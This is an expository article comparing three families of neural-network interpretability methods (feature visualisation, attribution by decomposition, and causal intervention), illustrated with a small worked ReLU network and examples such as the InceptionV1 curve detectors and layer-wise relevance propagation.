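# Feature visualisation, model decomposition and causal intervention: a comparison of three ways to explain deep networks

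## Three ways of explaining a deep network, shown on one small example

A deep neural network is a mathematical function that computes an output from an input in many successive steps, using a very large number of adjustable constants. It may take a photograph and output a probability for each of a thousand object names, or take a passage of text and output a probability for every word that could come next. Engineers choose the form of the function and the procedure that adjusts the constants, but they don't choose the values, and nobody can tell just by reading billions of these values why the network labelled a particular photograph "dog". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. Interpretability, also known as explainable AI, is the field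 that tries to narrow this gap. Most of its methods belong to one of three families: feature visualisation, decomposition and causal intervention.

### The parts of a network

A network receives its input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. A unit (or neuron) multiplies each number it receives by a constant called a weight, adds the products and one more constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Units that work side by side form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The activation of a unit or layer is its output for a given input. In convolutional networks, which are a standard design for images, a unit applies the same weights at every position in the picture, so its activation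 is a map of numbers. Such a unit is called a channel. According to the textbook chapter *Learned Features*, the first layers of these networks learn edges and simple textures, and later layers learn more complex patterns.

The gradient of a quantity is the list of its slopes, which measure how fast the quantity rises or falls as each input or weight changes slightly. Training repeatedly computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to the weights, then shifts the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

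Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. At each position in the text, an attention head computes how much weight to give the other positions and brings in information from them. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block transforms the numbers at each position separately. Heads and MLP blocks add their results to the stream without overwriting anything, so the stream after any layer equals the token's starting values plus the sum of all their contributions so far. Barez and colleagues cite this additive structure as a main reason transformers lend themselves to analysis.

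The term "feature" is harder to define. It means a property of the input that the network represents, such as "contains a wheel" or "is in French". Sometimes a single unit represents a feature, but often it corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed weighted combination of the activations of many units.

### Three questions, and other ways to sort the methods

Feature visualisation aims to find what a part of the network responds to most strongly. The article *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes this as what a network or its parts "are looking for". The analyst generates or finds inputs that make the value of a chosen unit, direction or class output as high as possible, and examines them.

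Decomposition divides a whole into parts. The whole can be a single prediction, divided into the contributions of the individual inputs; a score for such a contribution is called an attribution. The whole can also be a layer's activations, which a small auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder rebuilds from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. It can also be the network's weights.

Causal intervention tests how changing an input or an internal value affects a network's output. The analyst sets the value by hand, runs the rest of the network as usual, and compares the outputs.

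Surveys of the field group the methods differently. *Feature Visualization* names two main threads, visualisation and attribution, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* adds dimensionality reduction, which projects long lists of activations onto a few dimensions that people can look at. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) sorts methods by the part of the network under study (weights, neurons, subnetworks or internal representations) and excludes attribution to inputs.

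Two other surveys use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", whose rungs are association (what goes together with what), intervention (what follows if one acts) and counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise). *Causality-Inspired Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Neto, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2022) and *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) both place synthesised images and attribution maps on the lowest rung, association. However, they use "intervention" differently. Neto and colleagues treat altering an input and watching the output as close to Pearl's intervention. Wan and colleagues call this a counterfactual method and reserve "intervention" for changes to a model's internal representations or its training objective.

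A mediator is an internal quantity through which the input affects the output, such as a neuron, an attention head, a full layer or a direction. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) describes research on visualisation as generally not causal, and sparse autoencoders as correlational. Barez and colleagues list sparse autoencoders among the mechanistic methods, although they too want an intervention before anyone makes a causal claim.

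Sorting by question has a clear advantage over the ladder because it separates visualisation from attribution. Someone can know what excites a unit without knowing why this photograph got this label. The drawback is that some methods fit more than one category. Shapley values, for example, split a prediction into contributions, but an analyst calculates them by switching inputs on and off, which is a series of interventions.

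### One network, three explanations

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show how far the answers can diverge. The inputs x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, and the network computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − 2·x2)

y = 2·h1 + h2

The unit h1 becomes active only when the two inputs add up to more than 1. The unit h2 becomes active when x1 is more than twice x2, so that x2 suppresses it. At the four corners of the input square the values are:

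| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Feature visualisation looks for the input that makes y as large as possible, which here is (1,1), where y = 2. An analyst who sees only this input will conclude, correctly but incompletely, that the network responds to x1 and x2 together. It doesn't show that x1 alone already gives y = 1, half the maximum. The analyst can find this second route to a positive output by also visualising the hidden units, since h1 peaks at (1,1) and h2 at (1,0).

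In a real network nobody can try every input, so the analyst starts from one input and follows the gradient uphill. In the small network, with small steps, this search reaches (1,1) from five twelfths of all starting points. From another quarter it ends on the edge where x1 = 1, with y = 1 and no slope left to follow. From the remaining third it never moves, because both hidden units are off there and the gradient is zero.

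Decomposition divides a change in the output among the inputs. In this example, y rises from 0 on a baseline of (0,0) to 2 on the input (1,1). One way to divide this difference is to switch the inputs on one after the other. If x1 goes first, it adds 1, and x2 then adds another 1. If x2 goes first, it adds nothing, and x1 then adds 2. Averaging over the two orders gives the Shapley values, which are 1.5 for x1 and 0.5 for x2. Another method, integrated gradients, raises both inputs together along the straight line from (0,0) to (1,1) and integrates the slope of y with respect to each input. Both slopes are 0 over the first half of the line and 2 over the second half, so each input receives 1.

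Both splits add up to 2, so the sum cannot settle which is right. They differ because the two methods evaluate the network at different inputs. Switching inputs on one at a time includes the point (1,0), where h2 is active and x1 is credited for raising the output without x2. Along the straight line, x1 and x2 are always equal and h2 stays off, so the calculation misses this separate effect of x1. Changing the baseline also changes the split. Measured from (1,0), the difference in output is 1 and is all credited to x2; measured from (0,1), it is 2 and is all credited to x1. If the output is divided among hidden units instead of inputs, h1 accounts for all of it at (1,1) and h2 for none.

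For a causal intervention, we start with the input (1,1) and set one value to zero at a time. Setting x2 to zero lowers y by 1, and setting x1 to zero lowers it by 2. Removing a component's contribution in this way is called ablation. The two effects add up to 3, more than the whole output, because h1 is active only when both inputs are present, so each removal turns it off.

Interventions on the hidden units show why removing x2 lowers y less than removing x1 does. In activation patching, the analyst runs the network on one input but gives a unit the activation it has on another, the counterfactual input. When the network runs on (1,1) and the counterfactual input is (1,0), patching h1 lowers y by 2 and patching h2 raises it by 1. Removing x2 therefore loses the contribution of h1 and gains that of h2, for a net loss of 1. If the counterfactual input is (0,1), patching h1 again lowers y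 by 2, but patching h2 changes nothing, since h2 is zero on both inputs. So whether h2 matters to the decision on (1,1) depends on the counterfactual input. Patching h2 from (1,0) also gives y = 3, which no input can produce, because h1 and h2 are never both 1 in a normal run.

The importance of x2 at (1,1) depends on how it is measured. Its share is 0.5 when averaged over orders and 1 along the straight path. Removing x2 lowers y by 1, and the slope of y with respect to x2 at that point is 2. Each figure is correct for the question it was calculated to answer. It would be a mistake to use one in place of another, for example by reading the share of 0.5 as the effect of removing x2.

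### One decision or the whole model

The decomposition and intervention figures above concern one input, (1,1). They are local explanations, which the textbook chapter *Methods Overview* defines as explanations of individual predictions; global methods describe behaviour over a dataset. Wan and colleagues add a semi-local level between the two, for explanations of a category or concept that many samples share. Attribution is usually local, and feature visualisation is usually global, at least for the unit it visualises. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) contrasts methods that explain the response to an individual sample with visualisations that aim to show what a unit is generally sensitive to.

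Much of the work on causal intervention looks for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits that should reproduce a behaviour across a whole set of inputs from circuits that trace the decision on a single input.

A local explanation can fail a short distance away. Removing x2 lowers y at (1, 1), but at (0.6, 0.5) it raises y from 0.2 to 0.6, because h2 becomes active when x2 is removed. The usual way to get a global explanation from local ones is to average them. Over the four corners, removing x1 lowers y by 0.75 on average, and removing x2 lowers it by 0.25. These averages are accurate, but they don't show the reversal at (0.6, 0.5).

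A network this small also has a complete global explanation. Each hidden unit is either on or off, which divides the input square into four regions, and within each region y follows a simple formula.

| Active units | Output y | Share of the input square |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1/3 |
| h1 only | 2·(x1 + x2 − 1) | 5/12 |
| h2 only | x1 − 2·x2 | 1/6 |
| h1 and h2 | 3·x1 − 2 | 1/12 |

In the last row, where both units are active, the two effects of x2 cancel, so small changes in x2 don't affect the output. A reader who had seen only the earlier figures would not expect this. A list like this describes the network's behaviour completely, but it quickly becomes too long to use as networks grow. A single layer of 1,000 ReLU units could have up to 2^1,000 on-off patterns. For networks of practical size, analysts therefore have to rely on partial explanations and need a way to judge them.

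### Four yardsticks

An explanation is reproducible if another analyst, data sample or random seed yields the same one. This is one sense in which an explanation can be objective. Barez and colleagues measure agreement across seeds, settings and paraphrased inputs under stability. Under human interpretability, they measure whether different people read the same explanation in the same way, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Agreement between people matters most for images that somebody has to put into words. Neto and colleagues call the interpretation of visualisations "highly subjective and user-dependent".

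Two analysts can get different results from the small network for two distinct reasons. If they use different baselines, they get different contributions, but each can reproduce the other's result once they know the other's baseline. They may also end at different inputs after a gradient search, even if they make the same choices, because the search starts at a random point.

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes or predicts what the network does. A visualisation is faithful if a person who has seen the inputs that activate a unit most strongly can tell how the unit will respond to new ones. For attribution scores meant to estimate intervention effects, Barez and colleagues propose measuring faithfulness by the average absolute gap between score and measured effect. In the worked example, the removal effects are 2 and 1. The order-averaged scores of 1.5 and 0.5 differ from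 these by 0.5 each, and the straight-path scores of 1 and 1 are off by 1 and 0, so the average gap is 0.5 for both methods. That is a poor result only if the scores were meant to predict the effects of single removals, so any claim about faithfulness needs to state what the explanation is supposed to describe or predict.

A persuasive explanation can still be unfaithful, and Barez and colleagues complain that current practice rewards persuasion. Conciseness and stability can also conflict. Wan and colleagues compared twelve methods that produce heat maps, which mark the regions of an image that influenced a prediction. FinerCAM produced the most concise maps, but its maps also changed most when the researchers altered the images.

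An explanation takes computation and human labour. Removing each input in turn requires only one extra run per input. Averaging over all possible removal orders requires the output for every combination of inputs, which means four runs for two inputs but more than a million for twenty. Human labour is harder to count, and includes the hours spent choosing baselines and counterfactual inputs, looking at pictures, and naming what is in them.

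The last yardstick is fitness for high-stakes use, meaning whether an explanation is good enough to rely on where errors do serious harm. Wan and colleagues note that clinicians typically need an explanation of the individual diagnosis, while safety-critical applications may call for the model's complete decision logic. Barez and colleagues add guarantees that hold beyond the tested inputs, and proof that a capability is absent, which behavioural tests cannot supply. For example, the claim that removing x2 never raises the small network's output is true at all four corners but false at (0.6, 0.5), so testing only the corners would not be enough to certify it.

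## The case for feature visualisation: show what a unit responds to

Computing a unit's response to a given image takes one run of the network. Feature visualisation turns the problem round: the weights stay fixed, and the analyst searches for the image that produces the strongest response. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave this search a general form and called it activation maximisation:

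x* = the input x that maximises h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the activation of the chosen unit, and ‖x‖ is the overall size of the input (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values). Without a limit on size, the search could often raise the activation just by raising the contrast. For a unit in the first layer, the solution is a scaled copy of the unit's own weights. Deeper units have no such shortcut. Later methods often replace the fixed size with a penalty R(x), and the analyst chooses its weight λ:

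x* = the input x that maximises h(x) − λ·R(x)

### The search, step by step

Erhan and colleagues began with an image of random pixel values between 0 and 1. They computed the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to every pixel, changed the pixels slightly in the direction that increased the activation, and rescaled the image to the average norm of images in the dataset. They repeated this until the activation almost stopped rising.

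The first experiments used nine random starts on networks trained on handwritten digits and on photograph patches of 12 by 12 pixels. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern. When each unit's image was also shown to the other units, it mostly activated the unit it came from. But with patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the search no longer settled on a single pattern. Photographs today are far larger, so the starting point and the penalty now matter much more.

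The analyst also has to choose what to maximise. According to *Feature Visualization*, the target can be a unit at one position in the image, a whole channel, or an entire layer, for which the search maximises the sum of the squared activations (the "DeepDream" objective). The target can also be a class. A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each by the sum of all the exponentials. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) maximise a class's logit rather than its probability, because the probability can also rise when other logits fall.

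### Noise, and the assumptions that remove it

On a large image network, the search without any penalty produces fine, high-contrast speckle that people can't interpret. *Feature Visualization* traces part of the problem to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring ones. The gradient picks up a checkerboard pattern as it passes back through these layers, and each step adds some of this pattern to the image. The search does increase the activation, but often beyond its normal range. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) visualised a channel of the image generator Stable Diffusion whose activation is normally between 3 and 5. Their search raised it to 14.3 and produced an image that mixed fur textures and fragments of animals. Such images are far from the network's normal inputs, so they reveal little about how it normally works.

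The remedies steer the search towards images that resemble photographs, and each relies on an assumption about what photographs are like.

Smoothness penalties assume that neighbouring pixels are usually similar. The most common one, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbours. It suppresses speckle but also genuine edges. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) reports that penalising the size of the pixel values instead produces mostly grey images with a few edges and patches of colour.

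**Random transformations** shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, on the assumption that an object remains the same object when it moves a little. *Feature Visualization* used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and changes of scale of up to 5 per cent. A pattern that depends on exact pixel alignment loses its effect under these changes, while a recognisable shape keeps it.

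**Fourier parametrisation** describes the image as a sum of waves and adjusts the waves instead of the pixels. The analyst scales the waves so that all frequencies carry equal energy, and removes the correlations between colours found in the training set. This changes the direction of steepest ascent, and therefore which of many local maxima the search reaches, but not which images are maxima. Magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO) is a stricter version that fixes the strength of each frequency at its value in natural images and adjusts only the phases, which determine how the waves line up. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) applies MACO to concepts extracted from a network.

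**Diversity terms** help because a single optimised image may show only one of the things that activate a unit. The analyst optimises several images together and rewards differences between them, measured by how strongly pairs of channels respond together in each image. In one example from *Feature Visualization*, a single image suggested that a unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. Some of the diverse images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded to fur texture instead. Dataset examples, including a spoon with a fur-like texture, broadly confirmed this. Rewarding differences can also introduce unrelated details, so a new element in an image is not always something else the unit responds to.

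**Generative priors** replace these rules of thumb with a learned model of images. For a class c, the search maximises log p(c|x) + log p(x), where p(x) is the learned probability of the image x. By Bayes' rule, this sum equals log p(x|c) plus a constant. Alternatively, the analyst can search over the inputs of a generator, a network that turns short codes into realistic images. Montavon and colleagues warn that a prior fitted too closely to its data can hide the classifier's failures. For example, if a classifier labelled any image of a lawn "dog", a generator that always put a dog on the lawn would conceal the fault.

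*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that subtracting even a simple penalty λ·R(x) amounts to assuming a prior in which the probability of an image is proportional to exp(−λ·R(x)). Suppose an analyst maximises y − λ·(x1² + x2²), where y is the output of the small network in the previous section. With λ = 0.8, the best input is (1,1), with a value of 0.4. With λ = 0.9, the value at (1,1) falls to 0.2, and the best input is now about (0.56, 0), with a value of 0.28. This small change in the penalty changes the picture from "both inputs together" to "x1 alone", even though the network is the same.

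Recent proposals take their prior from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps. *DEXTER* (2025) optimises a text prompt so that the images Stable Diffusion generates from it activate the chosen neurons. Zhou and colleagues object that a prompt can express only what words can describe. Their own method guides the denoising directly. At each step it estimates the finished image, computes the gradient of the feature's activation on that estimate, and shifts the image accordingly. The aim is to draw samples from

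q(x) proportional to p(x)·exp(β·h(x))

where p(x) is the distribution of natural images and β sets the strength of the guidance. Among all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It also yields a range of images, where ordinary optimisation yields one extreme.

They tested the method on 100 features of the vision model DINOv3, at similar activation levels. Four people who didn't know which method had made the images rated them for clarity on a scale from 1 to 4. The new method averaged 2.92, against 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, an earlier prompt-based method. The ratings measure how clearly the images convey a shared concept, not whether the concept is right. Zhou and colleagues accept that a prior built on natural images may miss unnatural patterns that the model uses.

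### Classes, atlases and strongest examples

When the target is a class, the result is a class visualisation, a kind of prototype. The technique also works on transformers. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) maximised the logits of tissue and cancer types in a vision transformer, then asked pathologists to name the tissue in the resulting images.

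An activation atlas gives an overview of a whole layer. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) ran a million photographs through the image classifier InceptionV1 and recorded one layer's activations at a random position in each. They used an algorithm to arrange the activations on a plane, with similar ones close together, and divided the plane into a grid. For each cell, they averaged the activations, generated an image that would produce that average, and labelled the cell with the class the average most supports.

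The atlas led to testable predictions. One cell that supported "great white shark" resembled the red stitching of a baseball, and pasting a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale changed the label to "great white shark". Carter and colleagues tried ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each, and about two in five photographs switched to the predicted class. This is far from reliable, and they tested only one model, but people had devised the patches from the atlas's pictures alone. An atlas is also limited to activations that occur in the sampled photographs, and its layout depends on the arranging algorithm's settings and the grid size.

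In the simplest variant, which needs no optimisation, the analyst runs a dataset through the network and collects the inputs that activate the unit most. This is also the usual method for language models, because text consists of separate tokens and a small step along a gradient rarely leads to another word. A textbook chapter, also called *Feature Visualization*, describes neurons in a text network that fired at the ends of lines or in web addresses. Researchers found them by studying activations on the training data. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the technique to a text-to-image model. It records the peak activation of each of 49,152 features per dictionary on 100,000 prompts, then reruns the five strongest prompts for selected features. For features in the part of the model that processes text, a colour overlay shows the activation on each token.

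### The argument for synthetic images

The case for optimisation is that real examples, though natural and easy to collect, are hard to interpret. Erhan and colleagues name three difficulties: how many examples to keep, how to combine them, and which part of each input mattered. If a unit's strongest examples all show dogs on grass, the analyst can't tell from them whether the unit responds to the dog or to the grass. A synthetic image can help distinguish the two, because the search favours grass only if grass raises the activation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) conclude that visualisation establishes a causal link between the pattern and the unit's response.

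Szokalski and Modrzejewski report a case where feature visualisation helped. They used a sparse autoencoder to extract a feature from Stable Diffusion whose strongest dataset examples had no object or texture in common. The images optimised for this feature consistently showed strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. It became clear only from these images that the dataset examples shared a diagonal composition.

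The causal claim covers only the input's effect on the unit, not the unit's effect on the output. This is one way to reconcile it with Mueller and colleagues' view that visualisation research is generally not causal. The claim also weakens as the prior grows stronger. A generator trained on photographs may add grass to an image of a dog because dogs usually stand on grass, which brings back the correlation that optimisation was supposed to remove. The 2017 article *Feature Visualization* therefore places the methods on a spectrum, from no regularisation, which produces adversarial noise, to dataset examples, which are realistic but carry all the correlations in the data. No method on this spectrum offers both full realism and full isolation of the cause.

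Advocates also value visualisation as a global method. According to Fel, attribution maps show only which parts of an input influence a model, not what features it detects there. Visualisation needs no labelled data or predefined list of concepts, so it can reveal features that nobody thought to test for. Olah and colleagues were at first confused by units in InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. These "high-low frequency detectors" seem to help the network find object boundaries against blurred backgrounds.

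### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

The most thorough study of a visualised feature is *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), which examines ten units in an early layer of InceptionV1. The optimised image for each unit shows curves at a different orientation. The study set out to establish four claims: that curves themselves cause the units to respond, that the units respond to many kinds of curve, that they have no important second function, and that together they cover all orientations.

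They first added a diversity term and still got only curves. Then they looked at real photographs, focusing on unit 3b:379. Many of the photographs that activated it most strongly were of clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To see which part of a photograph mattered, they multiplied the activations in the previous layer by the weights leading to the unit and visualised the result, which showed the curves in the photographs.

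Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. High activations were associated with curves, but they are rare, and the unit responded weakly or not at all to most of the images labelled as curves. When the researchers weighted images by their contribution to the unit's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent. They attributed much of the remainder to labelling errors and noisy images. This is the weakest part of the evidence, because Cammarata, who did all the labelling, was an author of the study, and 55 per cent is a modest majority.

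In a cleaner test with artificial drawings, simple curves with the right orientation and curvature raised a unit's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Colour and brightness made little difference. Angles had a weaker effect, which grew as the researchers rounded them. When they rotated photographs of curves, the response of one unit faded as that of the next rose. But barely visible changes in a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so even a well-supported label such as "curve detector" doesn't predict every response.

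As a last check, Cammarata and colleagues rebuilt the curve detectors by hand in *Curve Circuits* (2021). They worked out from the weights how earlier line and edge units combine into curve detectors, then set the weights of an artificial network themselves. Its units approximated the original curve detectors across a range of radii and orientations.

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that certain units in InceptionV1 detect curves. Visualisation supplied the hypothesis, and the other six arguments tested it. These tests don't rule out that some rare, different input also activates the units. Other units in InceptionV1 clearly respond to several things. One responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. A single label for such a unit is wrong, however clear the picture. Examining units one at a time can also miss features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024)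 reports that sparse autoencoders uncovered additional curve detectors, which fill gaps in the original family and were not apparent from individual neurons.

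## The case for decomposing a prediction into contributions

Because a picture of what excites the "dog" output cannot explain one borderline photograph, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, turn to individual predictions. Decomposition methods give each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, a score φᵢ and require the scores to add up:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

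A decomposition gives each input feature a score, and the scores must add up to f(x) − f(x′). Here f(x) is the output for the actual input, and x′ is a baseline that represents the absence of information, such as a black image. Researchers call this requirement completeness, efficiency or local accuracy. Some methods use no baseline and divide up f(x) itself. A positive score counts as evidence for the output and a negative score as evidence against it.

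### Why the gradient is not enough

The gradient is easy to compute, but it measures how the output would change with the input, not how much each part of the input contributes to the output. In Montavon and colleagues' example of a car detector, the gradient shows what would make an image more or less of a car, while a decomposition should show what makes it a car.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) to show that a gradient can miss an input's contribution. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, and x is the only possible cause, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero because the function is flat beyond x = 1. In deep networks the gradient is also noisy. When Samek and colleagues ran an image classifier on consecutive video frames of a weightlifter, the gradient of the "barbell" output fluctuated much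 faster than the output itself.

The prediction of a linear model without a constant term is easy to decompose because each feature contributes its weight times its value. All the methods below give this result if the baseline is zero, but their results differ when the model is non-linear.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced a method, LRP for short, that works backwards from the output. Each unit k has a relevance Rₖ, and the analyst splits it among the units j that feed into it. The shares must add up to Rₖ, and the relevance of a lower unit is the sum of the shares it receives:

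Σⱼ Rⱼ←ₖ = Rₖ and Rⱼ = Σₖ Rⱼ←ₖ

Together these two conditions keep the total the same in every layer, from f(x) down to the pixels. Montavon and colleagues compare this to electric current, which flows into and out of each junction in equal amounts.

Conservation alone doesn't determine the split. For f = 3·x1 − x2 at the input (1,1), scores of 1.5 and 0.5 add up correctly to 2, but x2 lowers the output and ought to have a negative score. Bach and colleagues make the same point with a similar rule, and they define LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy. Their basic rule splits relevance in proportion to what each lower unit adds to the sum inside the upper one:

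Rⱼ←ₖ = (zⱼₖ / zₖ)·Rₖ, with zⱼₖ = aⱼ·wⱼₖ and zₖ = Σⱼ zⱼₖ + bₖ

Here aⱼ is the activation of the lower unit j, wⱼₖ is the weight connecting it to unit k, and bₖ is the bias, a constant that unit k adds to its sum.

The small network from the first section illustrates the rule. It computes h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), h2 = ReLU(x1 − 2·x2) and y = 2·h1 + h2. For the input (1, 0.25), h1 is 0.25, h2 is 0.5 and y is 1.

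1. Each hidden unit adds 0.5 to the output, so each has a relevance of 0.5.
2. The sum inside h1 is 0.25, made up of 1 from x1, 0.25 from x2 and −1 from the bias. The shares are therefore 2, 0.5 and −2.
3. The sum inside h2 is 0.5, made up of 1 from x1 and −0.5 from x2. The shares are 1 and −0.5.
4. In total, x1 receives 3, x2 receives 0, and −2 stays with the bias.

The contributions add up to the output, but x1's contribution alone is three times the output. Large terms inside h1 nearly cancel, and dividing by the small remainder inflates the shares. More fundamentally, Samek and colleagues show that in a ReLU network without biases, the basic rule gives the same scores as multiplying the gradient by the input, so noise in the gradient also appears in the scores.

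The main variants are attempts to stabilise the split:

- The ε-rule adds a small constant to the size of the denominator. Shares can no longer explode, but the constant absorbs some of the relevance.
- The αβ-rule treats positive and negative terms separately. It distributes α·Rₖ among the terms that raise the sum and −β·Rₖ among those that lower it, with α − β = 1.
- The γ-rule keeps all terms but increases the positive weights by a factor of 1 + γ, which suits the lower layers of convolutional networks.

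With α = 1 and β = 0, the relevance of h1 splits into 0.4 for x1 and 0.1 for x2, and all of h2's relevance goes to x1. The scores are now 0.9 for x1 and 0.1 for x2, and none goes to the bias, but the explanation no longer shows that x2 suppresses h2. With α = 2 and β = 1 it would, because h2 would pass 1 to x1 and −0.5 to x2.

Practitioners often use different rules in different layers. In a network that estimates age from faces, Samek and colleagues found the ε-rule's heat maps too intricate to interpret and a combination of rules much clearer. Montavon and colleagues instead suggest choosing between rules by testing their faithfulness, which involves removing the most relevant pixels first and measuring how fast the output falls.

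### Deep Taylor decomposition as a justification

The rules so far are plausible heuristics. Montavon and colleagues derive one of them from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value at a reference point plus, for each input, the slope there times the change in that input. If the function is zero at the reference point (a "root"), these products can serve as the inputs' scores. A suitable root for a whole deep network is hard to find, since the nearest one may be an image that looks just like the original. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore applies the expansion to one unit at a time.

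The analyst first assumes that the relevance of unit k is aₖ·cₖ, where cₖ is a positive constant, which makes relevance a ReLU function of the activations below. The analyst then shrinks the lower activations that have positive weights, in the same proportion, until the unit switches off at a point called the root. Each lower unit's score is the slope multiplied by the difference between its activation and its value at the root.

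In the example, the relevance of h1 is 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). Shrinking both inputs by a fifth leads to the root (0.8, 0.2). Both slopes are 2, so x1 receives 2·0.2 = 0.4 and x2 receives 2·0.05 = 0.1. For h2, only x1 shrinks, from 1 to 0.5, so x1 receives the full 0.5. The αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0 gives the same scores.

The derivation requires biases that are zero or negative, and it depends heavily on treating cₖ as constant, although in lower layers cₖ varies with the activations. Montavon and colleagues argue that it varies little because the dependence is indirect, which is reasonable but not a proof. Searching for the root in a different direction also yields a different rule, such as the γ-rule. The derivation therefore makes the rule's assumptions explicit but doesn't show that the rule is the only correct one.

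### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

Sundararajan and colleagues took the opposite route. They found that tests on data could not separate the errors of an attribution method from those of the model, so they began with axioms, meaning properties that any attribution should have. This led them to integrated gradients, the straight-line method already applied to the small network:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t·(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

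The method satisfies completeness. It also gives zero to any feature the function doesn't depend on, gives equal scores to features with identical roles and values, and is linear, so the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. It differs from LRP in satisfying implementation invariance, which requires that two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.

LRP fails this test. For non-negative inputs, ReLU(x1) and ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x2) are the same function. At (1,1), the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0 attributes the whole output to x1 in the first version and half to each input in the second. This is a serious fault if the goal is to find out which inputs matter. Someone studying how this particular network reaches its answer may accept that attributions depend on how the function is computed, but the rule still gives x2 credit for an output that x2 cannot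 change.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. The formula is

φᵢ = Σ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S of features that don't include i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present, minus the output when none are. The factor before the bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy efficiency, symmetry, linearity and the rule that a feature with no effect gets zero.

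Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the SHAP family of methods, uses a different set of axioms. The first is completeness, and the second requires a missing feature to score zero. The third, consistency, requires that a feature's score not fall when the model changes in a way that leaves the feature's contribution the same or larger in every combination of features. Only Shapley values satisfy all three, and *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) uses the same argument to reject an older method for decision trees. Trying every combination is rarely practical, so SHAP usually uses a sample of them.

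Integrated gradients and Shapley values can each be "unique" because their theorems cover different sets of candidate methods. Integrated gradients is the only symmetric method among those that follow a single path from baseline to input, whereas Shapley values average over many paths. If a model returns the smaller of two numbers, min(x1, x2), with baseline (0,0) and input (1,3), integrated gradients attributes the whole output to x1, while Shapley values attribute half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective". The consistency property would favour Shapley values, but it applies only to features that are fully on or off, which Shapley values already assume.

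The small network at (1, 0.25) gives a different split for every method:

| Method | x1 | x2 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, basic rule | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| LRP, γ = 1 | 1.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| LRP, α = 1, β = 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from (0,0) | 1.4 | −0.4 | none |
| Shapley values from (0,0) | 1 | 0 | none |

Even the sign of x2's contribution depends on the method. Raising x2 suppresses h2 along most of the straight line, so integrated gradients gives x2 a negative contribution. The αβ-rule gives it a positive one because it counts only x2's support for h1. Switching x2 fully on lowers the output by 0.5 through h2 and raises it by 0.5 through h1, so its Shapley value is zero.

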